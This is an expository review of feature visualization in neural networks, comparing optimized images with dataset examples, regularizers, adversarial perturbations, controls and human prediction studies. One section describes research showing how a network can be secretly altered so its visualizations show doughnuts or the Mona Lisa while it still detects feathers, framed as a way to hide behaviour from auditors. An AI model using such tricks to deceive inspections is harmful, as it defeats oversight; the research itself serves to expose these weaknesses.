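An optimized image often activates its neuron more than any photograph does, as Xiao and Kreiman found with their evolved images. It is a little odd to call such an image the neuron's "preferred input", because the neuron never receives anything like it in normal use. There is also a trade-off between realism and activation. When Fel and colleagues removed both the random crops and the added noise from MACO, the target activation rose from about 5 to nearly 12, but the images became less like real ones. The researcher's choice of settings therefore partly determines how strongly the final image activates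 the neuron.

The regularizer's influence isn't always large. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) varied the strength of one penalty a thousandfold on three ImageNet classifiers and found that the pictures stayed broadly stable and were easy to match to their classes. But changing a penalty's strength is a milder test than replacing it with another kind. The examples shown are also for output neurons, whose classes we already know. For a neuron in the middle of a network, we have no known answer to help us check whether a smooth curve in the picture came from the neuron or from a blurring regularizer.

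Fragmentary pictures are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Images for "bell pepper" often contain several shiny green pieces and no whole pepper. The network may have learned only the shiny skin, or adding another piece may have been easier for the ascent than forming a whole pepper. Nguyen and colleagues investigated this for five classes whose images were fragmentary or oddly placed. One was school buses, for which only 2% of the training photographs showed the standard view. They moved the standard views into classes of their own and trained a new network. Optimizing images for the new classes' neurons produced whole buses and standing dogs. In these cases, at least, the odd pictures reflected what the original neurons had learned.

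An optimized image can also fail to show what distinguishes its neuron from others. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune note that an image optimized for "hartebeest" is likely to activate the "impala" neuron too, since the two antelopes look alike, and another neuron can even end up with the higher activation. Claiming that only hartebeests activate the neuron therefore requires evidence about neurons for similar classes. One can instead maximize the probability that the network assigns to the class, but *Feature Visualization* reports that this produces worse images, perhaps because the easiest way to raise one probability is to suppress the alternatives.

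Starting again from different noise doesn't help as much as one would hope, because the runs often converge on similar images. For a neuron with several facets, we may see the same one every time. *Feature Visualization* therefore optimizes several images at once and rewards them for being different. For each image it computes a table of which channels are active together,

$$G_{ij} = \sum_{u,v} c_i(u,v)\,c_j(u,v)$$

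where *c<sub>i</sub>(u,v)* is the activation of channel *i* at position *(u,v)*, and it penalizes images whose tables are similar. For one neuron this produced several kinds of ball instead of one. The pressure to differ can also introduce things that have nothing to do with the neuron, such as stray eyes. Another option is to start from different real images.

### Sampling at a chosen activation

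Even a diverse set of images shows only the top of the neuron's range. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán (2020), in *Sampling the "Inverse Set" of a Neuron*, point out that real images seldom produce very high activations, and look instead for many images within a chosen range, from *z*₁ to *z*₂. They use a generator *G* and an encoder *E*, a network that summarizes an image as a list of numbers, and make the summaries as different as possible:

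$$\max_{c_1,\dots,c_n}\sum_{i,j}\lVert E(G(c_i)) - E(G(c_j))\rVert^2 \quad\text{with}\quad z_1 \le a(G(c_i)) \le z_2$$

Optimizing hundreds of images together takes too much memory, so the method starts with ten codes and stops optimizing as soon as all ten images fall within the target range. It then takes small further steps and keeps the images that stay within the range. About 85 of these steps give a total of 500 images.

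For a neuron in conv5 that responds to faces, the images with activations between 170 and 200 showed mostly human faces, and furry dog faces appeared between 260 and 300. Looking only at the maximum would have suggested that the neuron detects dog faces and hidden its response to human ones. For the "volcano" output, images at both high and low activations contained volcanoes, but those at high activations had more lava and smoke.

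This is the optimization counterpart of sampling top examples across the whole range, and it seems just as worthwhile. The generator's biases still affect the result, though, so it would be sensible to check the shift from people to dogs against photographs sorted by activation. The paper also reports that its images are more diverse than those of an earlier method, with an average distance of 5.58 compared with 4.82 for the volcano neuron. This comparison favours the paper's method, because that method maximizes the same encoder distance used to measure diversity.

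### Networks that fool the method

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) asked whether an optimized image has to reflect how a neuron responds to natural images at all, and they first built networks in which it does not.

They took InceptionV1 and one of its output neurons, *F*, which responds to feathers, along with another, *D*, which responds to doughnuts. They then trained a small classifier, *E*, that outputs 1 for natural images and 0 for images from the optimization process, including the initial noise. This is an easy task, and *E* was right 99.49% of the time. Three more neurons complete the circuit, which amounts to

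$$B = \max(0,\,D - kE),\qquad C = \max(0,\,F - k(1-E)),\qquad A = B + C$$

with *k* a very large number, say 1,000. For a photograph of a feather with *F* at 8, *E* is 1, so *B* is 0, *C* is 8 and *A* outputs 8. For a photograph of a doughnut, *A* outputs 0. When optimization begins from noise, *E* is 0, which shuts off *C* and leaves *A* equal to *D*. The ascent then draws a doughnut for a neuron that, on real photographs, responds only to feathers.

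Copies of this circuit shuffled the pictures for the entire output layer, and a small change made neurons' pictures show the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

A second trick needs no classifier. Optimized images usually activate neurons far more than natural ones do, so Geirhos and colleagues added neurons that stay inactive until the activation exceeds its highest value on natural images. In one layer of ResNet-50, this made the optimized images for all 512 channels nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

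Few people will meet a network that somebody has altered in this way, so the experiments matter most for audits, where a company might want to hide something from a regulator. To find out whether ordinary networks have a similar problem, Geirhos and colleagues compared how an unaltered InceptionV1 processes photographs and optimized images of the same class. They measured how similar the activations were in each layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through the first two thirds of the network, the optimized images scored around 0, so an optimized cat image was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of an aeroplane is. The similarity rose only in the last third.

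Some of this gap is expected. Photographs of cats also share sofas and carpets, which an image containing only what raises the activation should lack. Different colours and textures would also lower the similarity in the early layers, which Geirhos and colleagues accept as harmless. But the scores stay low in layers that respond to parts of objects, where the network should process an optimized image of a cat much as it processes a photograph of one. The check covers only one optimization method and one network, but it is still the most worrying result in the paper because it involved no tampering.

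Geirhos and colleagues' last argument is a proof about how well a neuron's most and least activating images can predict its response to other images. Suppose those two images produce activations of 10 and 0. Two neurons could share both images, yet one might output 9 for every other picture of a coin while the other outputs 0. Guessing 5 for a new coin picture limits the error to 5, and they prove that no method using only the two extreme images can guarantee a smaller error, even for functions much simpler than neural networks. The proof concerns the worst possible neuron. Trained neurons may be more predictable, but showing that requires evidence beyond the optimized image.

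Geirhos and colleagues see two ways forward: abandon activation maximization, or build networks with enough known structure to support a guarantee. VITAL takes the first route. A circuit that only makes the optimizer produce doughnuts would probably affect VITAL less than activation maximization, because VITAL's reference images for that neuron would be photographs of feathers. But VITAL optimizes for matching activations, which is similar to what the layer-by-layer check measures, so a high score on that check would be weaker evidence for VITAL than for a method with a less similar objective.

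Geirhos and colleagues recommend using images optimized with current methods to form hypotheses rather than to confirm them, and always looking at dataset examples as well. They add that even this combination may be unreliable, because other researchers have shown how to manipulate dataset examples too.

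## What is gained by starting the optimization from images the search has found?

Researchers used top examples and optimized images together long before Geirhos and colleagues recommended it. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) did so in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, for a network trained on unlabelled frames from 10 million YouTube videos. They tested every neuron on 37,000 pictures, 13,026 of them faces, to see how well its activation distinguished faces from other images. The best neuron was right 81.7% of the time, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face".

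To check that a face was the neuron's best input, Le and colleagues displayed the 48 test pictures that activated the neuron most. Separately, they optimized an image while holding the sum of its squared pixel values at 1, so that the activation couldn't rise just because the values grew. Both methods produced faces. They used both because the methods have "complementary strengths and weaknesses". A search may fit noise in the data, and an optimization may get stuck at a local peak.

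More than a third of the test pictures were faces, and the researchers had picked this neuron for its response to faces, so it isn't surprising that faces ranked highest. The optimized image is better evidence because the test pictures weren't used to make it.

*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) uses the same layout for sparse-dictionary directions inside an image generator. For one direction, the optimized images and the dataset examples both showed human figures. But at one of the three stages of image generation where the direction was most active, optimization produced only plain images.

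Starting the optimization from a top example lets us trace every change back to a real input, so we can see how the optimized image relates to the example. This is useful when the two methods disagree. If the top examples show a coin beside a wall and a separately optimized image shows coloured speckle, we can't tell how the two are related just by comparing them.

### The combined procedure

*DUNE* (2026), a method for separating the meanings of polysemantic neurons, starts with an ordinary dataset search. It ranks every combination of image and position, and the list can include several patches from one image because different parts of an image may show different things.

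Next, one groups the top examples by kind, usually by how similar their activations are in some layer of the network. If a neuron responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, each should form its own group. One then picks a starting image *x*₀ for each group, either a typical member or an average of several, and runs a separate optimization from each:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\,\big[a(x) - \lambda\, d(x, x_0)\big]$$

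The distance *d* between the image and its starting point replaces the regularizer or is added to existing ones. A large *λ* keeps the result close to the real image, while a *λ* of zero does not limit how far the ascent can move from it.

Finally, one examines both the optimized image and its difference from the starting image. The optimized image alone can mislead because it still contains whatever was in the starting image, whether or not it matters to the neuron.

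### A coin, a wall and a background pixel

An invented neuron with three inputs shows what each step can reveal. Let *c* be how clearly a coin appears in a game frame, *w* how clearly a wall appears, and *b* the brightness of one background pixel, each between 0 and 1. The neuron computes

$$a = \max(0,\; 2c + 3b - 0.5)$$

It responds to the coin and the background pixel and ignores the wall. In the recorded frames, however, the coin and the wall always occur together, and *b* is always 0.

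The dataset search returns the frame (1, 1, 0), in which the coin and wall are fully visible and the neuron's activation is 1.5. We can't tell from the data whether the coin or the wall is responsible, and the background pixel looks irrelevant.

Suppose we start the optimization from noise instead, say from (0.1, 0.5, 0.05). The sum inside the brackets is 0.2 + 0.15 − 0.5, or −0.15, so the neuron outputs 0. A slightly different image also gives 0, so the gradient is zero and the ascent never begins. We could avoid this by optimizing the sum before the cut-off at zero. The ascent would then reach (1, 0.5, 1), with the wall still at its random starting value.

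Gradient ascent from the top example makes progress immediately. The gradient is 2 for the coin, 0 for the wall and 3 for the background pixel, *b*. The coin is already at its maximum, so only *b* changes. Without a penalty, *b* rises to 1 and the activation rises to 4.5, three times the highest activation from any recorded frame. The agent never encounters the resulting input in play.

If we now add a penalty of 5 times the squared distance from the start, raising *b* increases the activation by 3*b* and the penalty by 5*b*². The slope of activation minus penalty is 3 − 10*b*, which reaches zero at *b* = 0.3, so the ascent stops at (1, 1, 0.3) with an activation of 2.4.

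The difference image shows only a faint background pixel, and the search couldn't have revealed that this pixel matters. The coin is unchanged because it can't get any clearer, and the wall is unchanged because it has no effect. The difference image can't distinguish these two cases, so we have to edit the frame. Deleting the wall leaves the activation at 1.5, while deleting the coin reduces it to 0.

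The optimization can also separate the effects of the coin and the wall if we lower the activation instead of raising it, or start from a weaker example. With the same penalty, lowering the activation from the top example dims the coin to 0.8 and leaves the wall unchanged. Raising it from a frame in which both are faint strengthens the coin from 0.3 to 0.5 and again leaves the wall unchanged.

| Start (*c*, *w*, *b*) | What is done | Result | Activation |
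|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (0.1, 0.5, 0.05) | Raise, no penalty | No change | 0 → 0 |
| Top example (1, 1, 0) | Raise, no penalty | (1, 1, 1) | 1.5 → 4.5 |
| Top example (1, 1, 0) | Raise, with penalty | (1, 1, 0.3) | 1.5 → 2.4 |
| Top example (1, 1, 0) | Lower, with penalty | (0.8, 1, 0) | 1.5 → 1.1 |
| Weak example (0.3, 0.3, 0) | Raise, with penalty | (0.5, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.1 → 1.4 |

### One start for each kind of image

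Neurons often respond to several different kinds of image, or facets. A "grocery store" neuron, for example, has to respond both to rows of fruit and to a shop front. Gradient ascent from noise tends to find only one facet or to mix them. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, suspected that noise doesn't favor any one facet, so different parts of the image develop towards different ones. If so, starting from an image that already resembles one facet should produce a cleaner picture of it.

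They used CaffeNet, a relative of AlexNet. For an output neuron, they took all of the roughly 1,300 training photographs of its class. For a neuron inside the network, they took the 1,000 images, out of 50,000, that activated it most. They described each image by its 4,096 activations in a late layer, compressed these to 50 numbers, and placed the images on a two-dimensional map with similar images close together. An algorithm divided the map into ten groups. For each group, they averaged the 15 images nearest the centre, which gives a blurry picture with roughly the right colours and layout, and started the optimization from this average. Averages of 15 worked better than single images or averages of 50, 100 or 200.

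The images optimized for a single neuron varied widely. Those for the "bell pepper" neuron showed a single red pepper on white, a group of red peppers, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant. Those for the "movie theater" neuron showed rows of seats and the outside of the building, by day and by night. The images for a neuron hardly differed in the first two layers of the network, but they became increasingly distinct from the third layer on.

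The most instructive picture came from the "fishing reel" neuron. Photographs of this class often show a freshly caught fish. When the ascent began from a fish lying on grass, it added more fish rather than a reel. Top examples could have shown that fish and reels appear together, but not that adding fish would raise the neuron's activation. The same problem arises with the lawn mower on the grass.

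Nguyen and colleagues didn't penalize distance from the starting image, and the ascent sometimes moved far from it. One group of images for the "ostrich" neuron showed wild dogs, cows and giraffes, but the ascent from their average produced an ostrich. Ascents that started from stuffed peppers ended in whole peppers. The network may never have learned to connect the stuffing with peppers, or whole peppers may be so common in the training data that most ascents end in them. If the first explanation is right, stuffed peppers activate the neuron only because of their skin, while the second allows the stuffing to matter too.

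For many neurons in two of the late layers, the ascent produced nearly the same picture from every starting image. One neuron's top images included scuba divers, turtles, sharks, human faces and trucks, but the ascent kept producing something like a turtle with goggles. Perhaps the neuron responds to a round outline that all these images share, or it has several meanings and the ascent ends at only one of them. The researchers tried two methods of marking which pixels drove the activation, but the results didn't settle the question. A penalty on distance in a late layer didn't help in their preliminary tests either.

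The number of pictures also doesn't measure how many facets a neuron has. The researchers chose ten groups by hand, and starting the optimization from ten points produces ten pictures for any neuron. To count facets, one would have to show that some of the pictures stay distinct when the number of groups changes.

### Staying close to one real image

Averages are useful for finding out which kinds of image activate a neuron. To find out what the neuron responds to in one particular photograph, we have to start the optimization from that photograph and stay near it. *Feature Accentuation* (2024), by Hamblin and colleagues, describes how to do this. Its main contribution is its way of measuring distance from the photograph.

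Pixel difference is a poor measure of how different two images look. If one plain image has a brightness of 100 everywhere, another has 104 everywhere, and a third has alternating stripes of 100 and 104, the average squared difference is 16 between the plain images but only 8 between the striped image and either plain one. By this measure the striped image lies between the other two, although to us it looks the most different. A pixel penalty is therefore small for faint patterns, and Hamblin and colleagues found that the ascent spread them across the whole image, including the background.

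They measured distance in one of the network's early layers instead:

$$d(x, x_0) = \lVert f_\ell(x) - f_\ell(x_0) \rVert$$

where *f<sub>ℓ</sub>* gives all the activations in layer *ℓ*. Early layers detect edges, so faint stripes count as a large change. With this penalty the changes gathered on the parts of the photograph that already drove the neuron. A penalty in a late layer allowed distortions, because very different images can have similar activations there. At each step they also cropped the image and its starting photograph at the same 16 random places and added a little noise.

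Starting the optimization from a misclassified image can help explain the mistake. InceptionV1 had labelled a photograph of a barber's shop as a truck. Changing the photograph to raise the truck output turned a wrinkled curtain into the side of a truck, which suggests that the curtain caused the error. In another photograph, which the network had labelled as a chainsaw, raising the chainsaw output turned orange-tipped arrows into the saw's handle and blade.

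But the ascent can also add things that have no basis in the photograph. Hamblin and colleagues started from a photograph of an iguana and raised the outputs that it suppressed most. One was "school bus", and parts of a school bus appeared, although the network had not detected anything like a bus in the iguana. Conversely, a photograph that already shows the neuron's ideal input won't change at all, like the coin in the example above. So the amount that part of a photograph changes doesn't measure how much that part mattered.

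To fix this, they show the changes only where a separate method finds that the original pixels affected the neuron. They set the cut-off for "affected" from many photographs together, because a cut-off set within each photograph would always mark some region as important, even in the iguana photograph.

Hamblin and colleagues also repeated the layer-by-layer check that Geirhos and colleagues had used against images optimized from noise. They optimized 1,751 correctly classified photographs from 50 classes, each towards its own class, and compared the activations with those of other photographs of that class. In most layers, the optimized images resembled the photographs more closely than the photographs resembled each other. Images optimized from noise did poorly again. The success is partly due to the method's design, since it starts from a photograph of the right class and its penalty limits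 changes in the early layers' activations. An image that is more typical than any real one may also have lost what was distinctive about the photograph we wanted to explain. Hamblin and colleagues acknowledge that the optimized image can activate paths through the network that belong to other photographs.

The most direct evidence comes from a test with 298 people and 50 neurons. For each neuron, the researchers chose an image that activated it strongly but that the network represented as differently as possible from the top example. They then showed people two more images, both similar to the chosen one, and asked which one activated the neuron. People given no explanation were right 50.3% of the time, about chance. Those who saw the top example were right 55.9% of the time, and those who saw the optimized version of the chosen image were right 58.4% of the time.

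The researchers report a statistically significant advantage for their method, but the difference is small, at 2.5 percentage points, and the comparison favoured their method. The explanation it was compared with was a single top example, and the researchers had selected the chosen image because it was unlike that example. A comparison with several top examples from the same group as the chosen image would have been fairer, and would have shown whether the optimization adds anything beyond good grouping.

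### The almost invisible change

Anyone who starts from a real image and stays close to it faces a serious objection. The ascent may produce something like the school bus labelled "ostrich", which the network misreads although people hardly see a change. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, described the effect. Given an image *x* and a wrong label *l*, they looked for the smallest change *r* that makes the network *f* give that label:

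$$\min_r \lVert r \rVert \quad\text{with}\quad f(x + r) = l,\quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

They succeeded on every network with every image they tried. In their illustrations for AlexNet, the label was always "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 AlexNet examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary picture.

Random changes to an image are far less harmful than changes aimed at the network. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hardly readable, but a network still got 51% of them right. Targeted changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced that to 0%. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the weakness mainly to networks adding up their inputs linearly, as in the earlier example with 154,587 pixel values. Researchers have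 since worked on attacks and defences for more than a decade, but the title of a 2026 paper, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, suggests that the problem remains.

Szegedy and colleagues solved nearly the same equation as the one for the combined procedure. Both methods start from a real image and search for a large effect at a small distance. Penalizing pixel distance encourages almost invisible changes, because they are penalized least. Suppose the ascent doubles a neuron's activation and the picture still shows a coin beside a wall. We might credit the coin when the increase came from a pattern we can't see. Starting from a real image guarantees only that the first image is on-distribution.

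Some of these changes are meaningful. Changes made for one digit network also misled others, at rates between 2% and 87% depending on the pair, which suggests that the networks share whatever the changes exploit. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) found that averaging the changes from several networks can bring out shapes that people recognize, such as a frog. Some of the apparent noise may therefore contain very faint shapes of this kind, but this doesn't help someone who has a single network and sees only speckle.

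The regularizers that work against noise also help here, as does the penalty in an early layer. A more drastic option is to edit the photograph through an image generator instead of changing its pixels directly. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) does this with Stable Diffusion, which generates images by gradually removing noise. The method first finds the settings with which Stable Diffusion reproduces the photograph, then adjusts them to change the output of the classifier under study, with a penalty for moving away from the original. The paper also uses the generator to raise or lower the activation of single neurons. Other researchers had labelled one ResNet50 neuron as a misleading cue for "fiddler crab", and the generated images linked it to sand.

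A related technique adds noise to the real image until some of its details disappear, then removes the noise while steering towards the desired output. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes this as the standard approach. Adding more noise preserves less of the original image.

Such a generator makes invisible patterns much harder to produce, and the changes are usually large enough to see. But as with the lawn mower's grass, the generator may add sand to a crab only because its training pictures showed crabs with sand.

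### Controls

No method of generating images rules out every misleading result, so the conclusions have to rest on comparisons. The easiest is to vary the starting image. If we start only from the images that activate the neuron most, a feature of the result may come from the neuron or from the starting image. Weakly activating images help to separate these possibilities because they leave room for the relevant parts to grow, as the faint coin did in the example.

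Starting from random images shows what the optimization adds regardless of the starting image. If raising a neuron's activation adds a coin to every frame, even frames of empty sky, then coins activate the neuron, but this doesn't explain why a particular top example activated it. The school bus that appeared on the iguana illustrates this problem. Starting from noise is also useful, because a feature that appears there can't have come from a photograph.

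Another check is to replace the neuron with a random direction, or the network's weights with random numbers. Szegedy and colleagues found that the top images for random directions in a layer looked about as coherent as those for single neurons, so running the procedure on a few random directions shows how much apparent meaning to expect by chance. Hamblin and colleagues randomized the weights of more and more layers and repeated the optimization each time. The changes to the image drifted towards unrelated targets and eventually stopped. If they had stayed the same, they would have reflected the photograph or the regularizer rather than what the network had learned.

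The number of steps matters too. In the example, with a step size of 0.05, the background pixel rises to 0.15 after one step with or without the penalty. With the penalty, it then rises to 0.225 and 0.2625 and settles at 0.3. Without the penalty, it reaches 1 in seven steps. Saving the image after 10, 100 and 1,000 steps shows which changes come first and whether they last. If the step size is too large, the image can move far from the starting image in the first few steps and never return. Several values of *λ* are also worth trying, because Hamblin and colleagues found that only a limited range produces anything visibly between the unpenalized result and the unchanged photograph. The range differed between networks but was much the same for different images in one network, so a researcher needs to find it only once per network.

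Lowering the activation deserves as much attention as raising it. Top examples usually contain the relevant feature at nearly full strength, so the ascent has little to add, while the descent has to weaken whatever the neuron responds to. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, tested the value of showing both. They studied sparse-dictionary directions in image networks, where two directions can activate on nearly the same bird photographs although one stands for the presence of a pattern and the other for its density. For a direction *w<sub>k</sub>* with activation *z<sub>k</sub>* at some patch of the image, they changed the network's representation *h* of that patch to

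$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\,z_k w_k$$

and had another network turn the changed representation back into a picture. A *γ* of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the feature and 2 doubles it. No ascent on pixels takes place, which avoids invisible pixel patterns, but the network that draws the picture can again add things that have nothing to do with the direction.

They then gave a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, different sets of evidence about 1,000 directions and asked which of two similar photographs activated a direction more. On bird photographs, with the image network DINOv3, its accuracy was 66.3% with top examples alone and 68.2% when they added the pictures edited to raise or lower the activation. Adding photographs with low activations instead brought accuracy to 73.0%, and using all three kinds of evidence brought it to 74.8%. On ImageNet with the same network, adding the edited pictures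 to the top examples reduced accuracy from 74.7% to 71.4%.

The edited pictures seem to help most where many properties occur together, as they do on birds, and can distract elsewhere. Any dataset search already provides photographs with low activations, and anyone planning to optimize should probably look at those first. People may also use the edited pictures differently than a language model does.

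In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) instead started from an image they had already optimized for the neuron, then edited it to lower the activation. They needed no gradient, because an evolutionary algorithm changed the image generator's input codes. For 77 output neurons of an adversarially trained ResNet50, the edits lowered the activation by 111% on average, to below zero. The edits made fairly large changes to the pixels, partly because the network was robust and partly because silencing a neuron takes a larger change than causing a wrong label. These changes looked meaningful rather than like noise, but they might have been harder to see with a less robust network or without the generator.

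They also ran the opposite search, for images that differ as much as possible from the optimized one but activate the neuron almost as strongly. These images kept about two thirds of the activation. Maximizing the difference in pixels mostly changed brightness and contrast, while maximizing it in later layers changed texture and pose. This search finds which changes to an image leave the neuron strongly active, which neither ascent nor descent shows directly. For the coin neuron, the most different input that still gives 1.5 is (0, 0, 0.67), with no coin and no wall, so the background pixel can replace the coin.

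One should also compare an optimized image's activation with the range that real data produce. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied input optimization to a model that predicts brain activity. For a face area, the predicted response to an optimized image was about four times as large as the response to a portrait photograph. Such an image may show the direction in which the response increases, but it provides little information about how the area responds to faces people see.

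If optimization starts from the strongest example, its first successful step raises the activation above any in the dataset. Starting from examples with middling activations and stopping at the dataset's maximum avoids this. The weak example in the table rises only from 0.1 to 1.4, below the recorded maximum of 1.5. Yet its background pixel ends at 0.3, a value that no recorded frame contains, so an input can differ from the data even when its activation is within the recorded range.

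We can check the optimized input by going back to the data. Augustin and colleagues did this after generating images on which two classifiers disagreed. One classifier labelled generated pictures of stone bridges as "steel arch bridge". The researchers searched billions of real images for arch bridges, and the classifier made the same mistake on the stone bridges they found. For the coin neuron, we would look for frames in which the background pixel is lit. If a wider search finds some and the neuron responds to them, the optimization has revealed a meaning that the first search missed. If there are none, the neuron's weights make it respond to the pixel, but that response has played no part in the recorded games.

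## Which method gives the better evidence when the two are tested against each other?

The answer depends on the test, as the coin neuron with the background pixel shows. The fully optimized frame activates the neuron more than any recorded frame does, so optimization does better on activation strength. But no recorded frame has that pixel lit, so the optimized frame is further from the data. The recorded example, which contains a coin, would also be more useful than the pixel for predicting how the neuron will respond to new frames.

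Published comparisons judge an input by how strongly it activates the neuron, how well a person who has seen it can predict new activations, and how close it stays to real data. A method can do well on one of these standards and badly on the others.

### How strongly the input activates the neuron

On activation, optimization should nearly always win. If *X* is the set of all possible inputs and *D* is the dataset, which is a small part of *X*, then

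$$\max_{x \in X} a(x) \;\ge\; \max_{x \in D} a(x)$$

Optimization can produce a lower activation than dataset search only if the ascent gets stuck before it finds an input that activates the neuron as strongly as the best real example. Comparing activations therefore tests the optimizer more than it tests the explanation of what the neuron encodes.

Getting stuck is a serious risk with text, because a word can't change by a small step. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, looked for a way to avoid this. They used a small network that reads image captions. One half predicts the next word, and the other predicts visual features of the captioned picture.

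The network first turns each word into a list of 1,024 numbers. One could run gradient ascent directly on those numbers, but the resulting list needn't correspond to any word. The optimized lists had an average similarity of only 0.24 to the nearest real word, on a scale where 1 means pointing in the same direction.

Their best method gives every word in the vocabulary a probability at each position in a five-word phrase, and feeds the network the corresponding mixture of word lists. The gradient changes the probabilities. To stop the ascent from settling on a blend of many words, the method sharpens the mixture as it goes:

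$$p_v = \frac{\exp\big[(\log \pi_v + g_v)/\tau\big]}{\sum_u \exp\big[(\log \pi_u + g_u)/\tau\big]}$$

Here *π<sub>v</sub>* is the current probability of word *v*, *g<sub>v</sub>* is random noise, *τ* is a "temperature" that falls slowly during the ascent, and the sum runs over all words *u*. Without the noise, two words with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 would keep those values at a temperature of 1, but would get 0.98 and 0.02 at a temperature of 0.1. By the end of the ascent, almost all the probability at each position is on one word.

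The phrases made this way activated their targets more than the best phrases in the captions did, both for 160 randomly chosen output neurons and for groups of neurons deeper inside. The difference was highly significant in all four comparisons. Three simpler ways of optimizing text couldn't compete with the search. Some of the winning phrases look like this (the misspellings come from the network's own vocabulary):

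| Neuron | Best phrase in the captions | Activation | Optimized phrase | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual half, no. 315 | pizza a sandwich and appetizers | 48.44 | fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas | 64.46 |
| Predicts "race" | finish line at a horse | 9.45 | horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they | 13.32 |
| Predicts "left" | a giraffe looks to its | 10.64 | fest stares stares to their | 13.22 |

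Poerner and colleagues assume that the more strongly a phrase activates a neuron, the better it represents that neuron. The food neuron is a good reason to doubt this. Its optimized phrase scores a third higher than the caption, but the caption gives a clearer idea of what the neuron does. The phrase includes "fangs", and few people would conclude that the neuron has much to do with them. The ascent fills each position with whichever word raises the activation most, so it produces a string unlike any caption.

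The "race" neuron is better evidence for input optimization. The caption mentions only horses, while the optimized phrase adds motorcycles, which suggests a second facet. One could check this with captions about motorcycle races. The comparison slightly disadvantages dataset search, though, because it shows only one caption phrase per neuron, and motorcycles might have appeared a few places further down the search results.

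They also noticed that optimized phrases for the visual half rarely contain function words such as "a" and "under", and inferred that this half of the network seems not to respond to them. This inference goes further than the evidence. If "pizza" raises an activation by 12 and "and" raises it by 1, the ascent will never put "and" in one of its five positions, even though the neuron responds to it. Deleting the function words from real captions would be a more direct test.

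For images, the gap is the fourfold one in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*. The brain model in that study takes in what a video network computes from a picture and outputs the expected response at about 20,000 points on the cortex, in units where zero is the average. For the 104 points that make up an area known to respond to faces, the predictions were:

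| Image | Predicted response of the face area |
|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.020 |
| Drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Optimized image | 0.339 |

Measured from the response to noise instead of from zero, the response to the optimized image is 3.6 times the response to the photograph. These responses are a model's predictions. Nobody showed the optimized image to a person in a scanner, so we don't know whether a real face area would respond so strongly. The study also used only one photograph and one drawing, and didn't pick them for a high predicted response. A search through thousands of portraits would probably have found one well above 0.080, so the gap between optimization and a proper dataset search is probably smaller than fourfold.

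Two further observations from the same study count against using activation to choose between images. The image that looked most like a face, with a clear eye, nose and mouth, did not have the highest activation. And an image optimized in colour reached 0.343, almost the same as the grey image's 0.339, but had a layer of fine pink and teal texture over the face. The texture apparently produced some of the activation that facial features produced in the grey image, a difference that can't be detected from the activation values alone.

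### How well people can predict new activations

If an image explains a neuron, someone who has seen it should be better at guessing what else will activate the neuron. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They used channels of InceptionV1, the classifier with the curve detectors, and made the optimized images with the method from *Feature Visualization*.

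Ten participants saw nine images that activated a channel very strongly on one side of the screen and nine that activated it least on the other. Two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's activation range, appeared between them, and the participant had to pick the one that would activate the channel. The reference images were ImageNet photographs in some trials and optimized images in others.

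Participants were right 92% of the time with photographs as references, 82% with optimized images, and close to the 50% expected from guessing with no references. They were also more confident with photographs, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly.

To see what these percentages mean, suppose that a participant knows the answer in a share *k* of the trials and guesses in the rest. Half of the guesses will be right, so the accuracy *A* is

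$$A = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad k = 2A - 1$$

If people either knew the answer or guessed between two options, an accuracy of 92% would mean they knew it in 84% of trials, and 82% would mean they knew it in 64%. In reality people can also be partly sure, but the formula shows that a ten-point gap near the top of the scale is large.

A second experiment with 23 people found a wider gap, 91% against 72%. When participants saw only one strongly activating image and no weak ones, the figures fell to 73% and 64%, so the number of examples mattered about as much as their kind. People who knew about neural networks did no better than people who didn't. Choosing channels whose optimized images looked easy to interpret didn't help much either, which counts against the common suspicion that published pictures are the few good ones.

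This is strong evidence that dataset search helps people predict a neuron's responses, but the task suits dataset search particularly well. A participant who has seen nine mowers on grass will correctly pick a tenth without knowing whether the neuron responds to the mower or the grass. The correlation between the two makes top examples ambiguous about causes, but it helps with prediction because the new photographs contain it too. The two photographs also came from opposite ends of the neuron's response range, whereas most images a network processes fall somewhere in between. Borowski and colleagues chose extremes deliberately, to find the best performance that the images could support. Testing with natural images also gives dataset search an advantage, but they reply that explanations are mainly meant for how a network treats natural inputs. That is a fair reply if the goal is prediction,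 but it doesn't settle what causes the neuron to respond.

Reviewers and audiences also raised this point, so the group designed a new experiment. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict the effect of an intervention. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel, made two copies, and covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels in each. They placed one square to make the channel's activation as low as possible and the other to keep it as high as possible. Participants had to say which copy activated the channel more.

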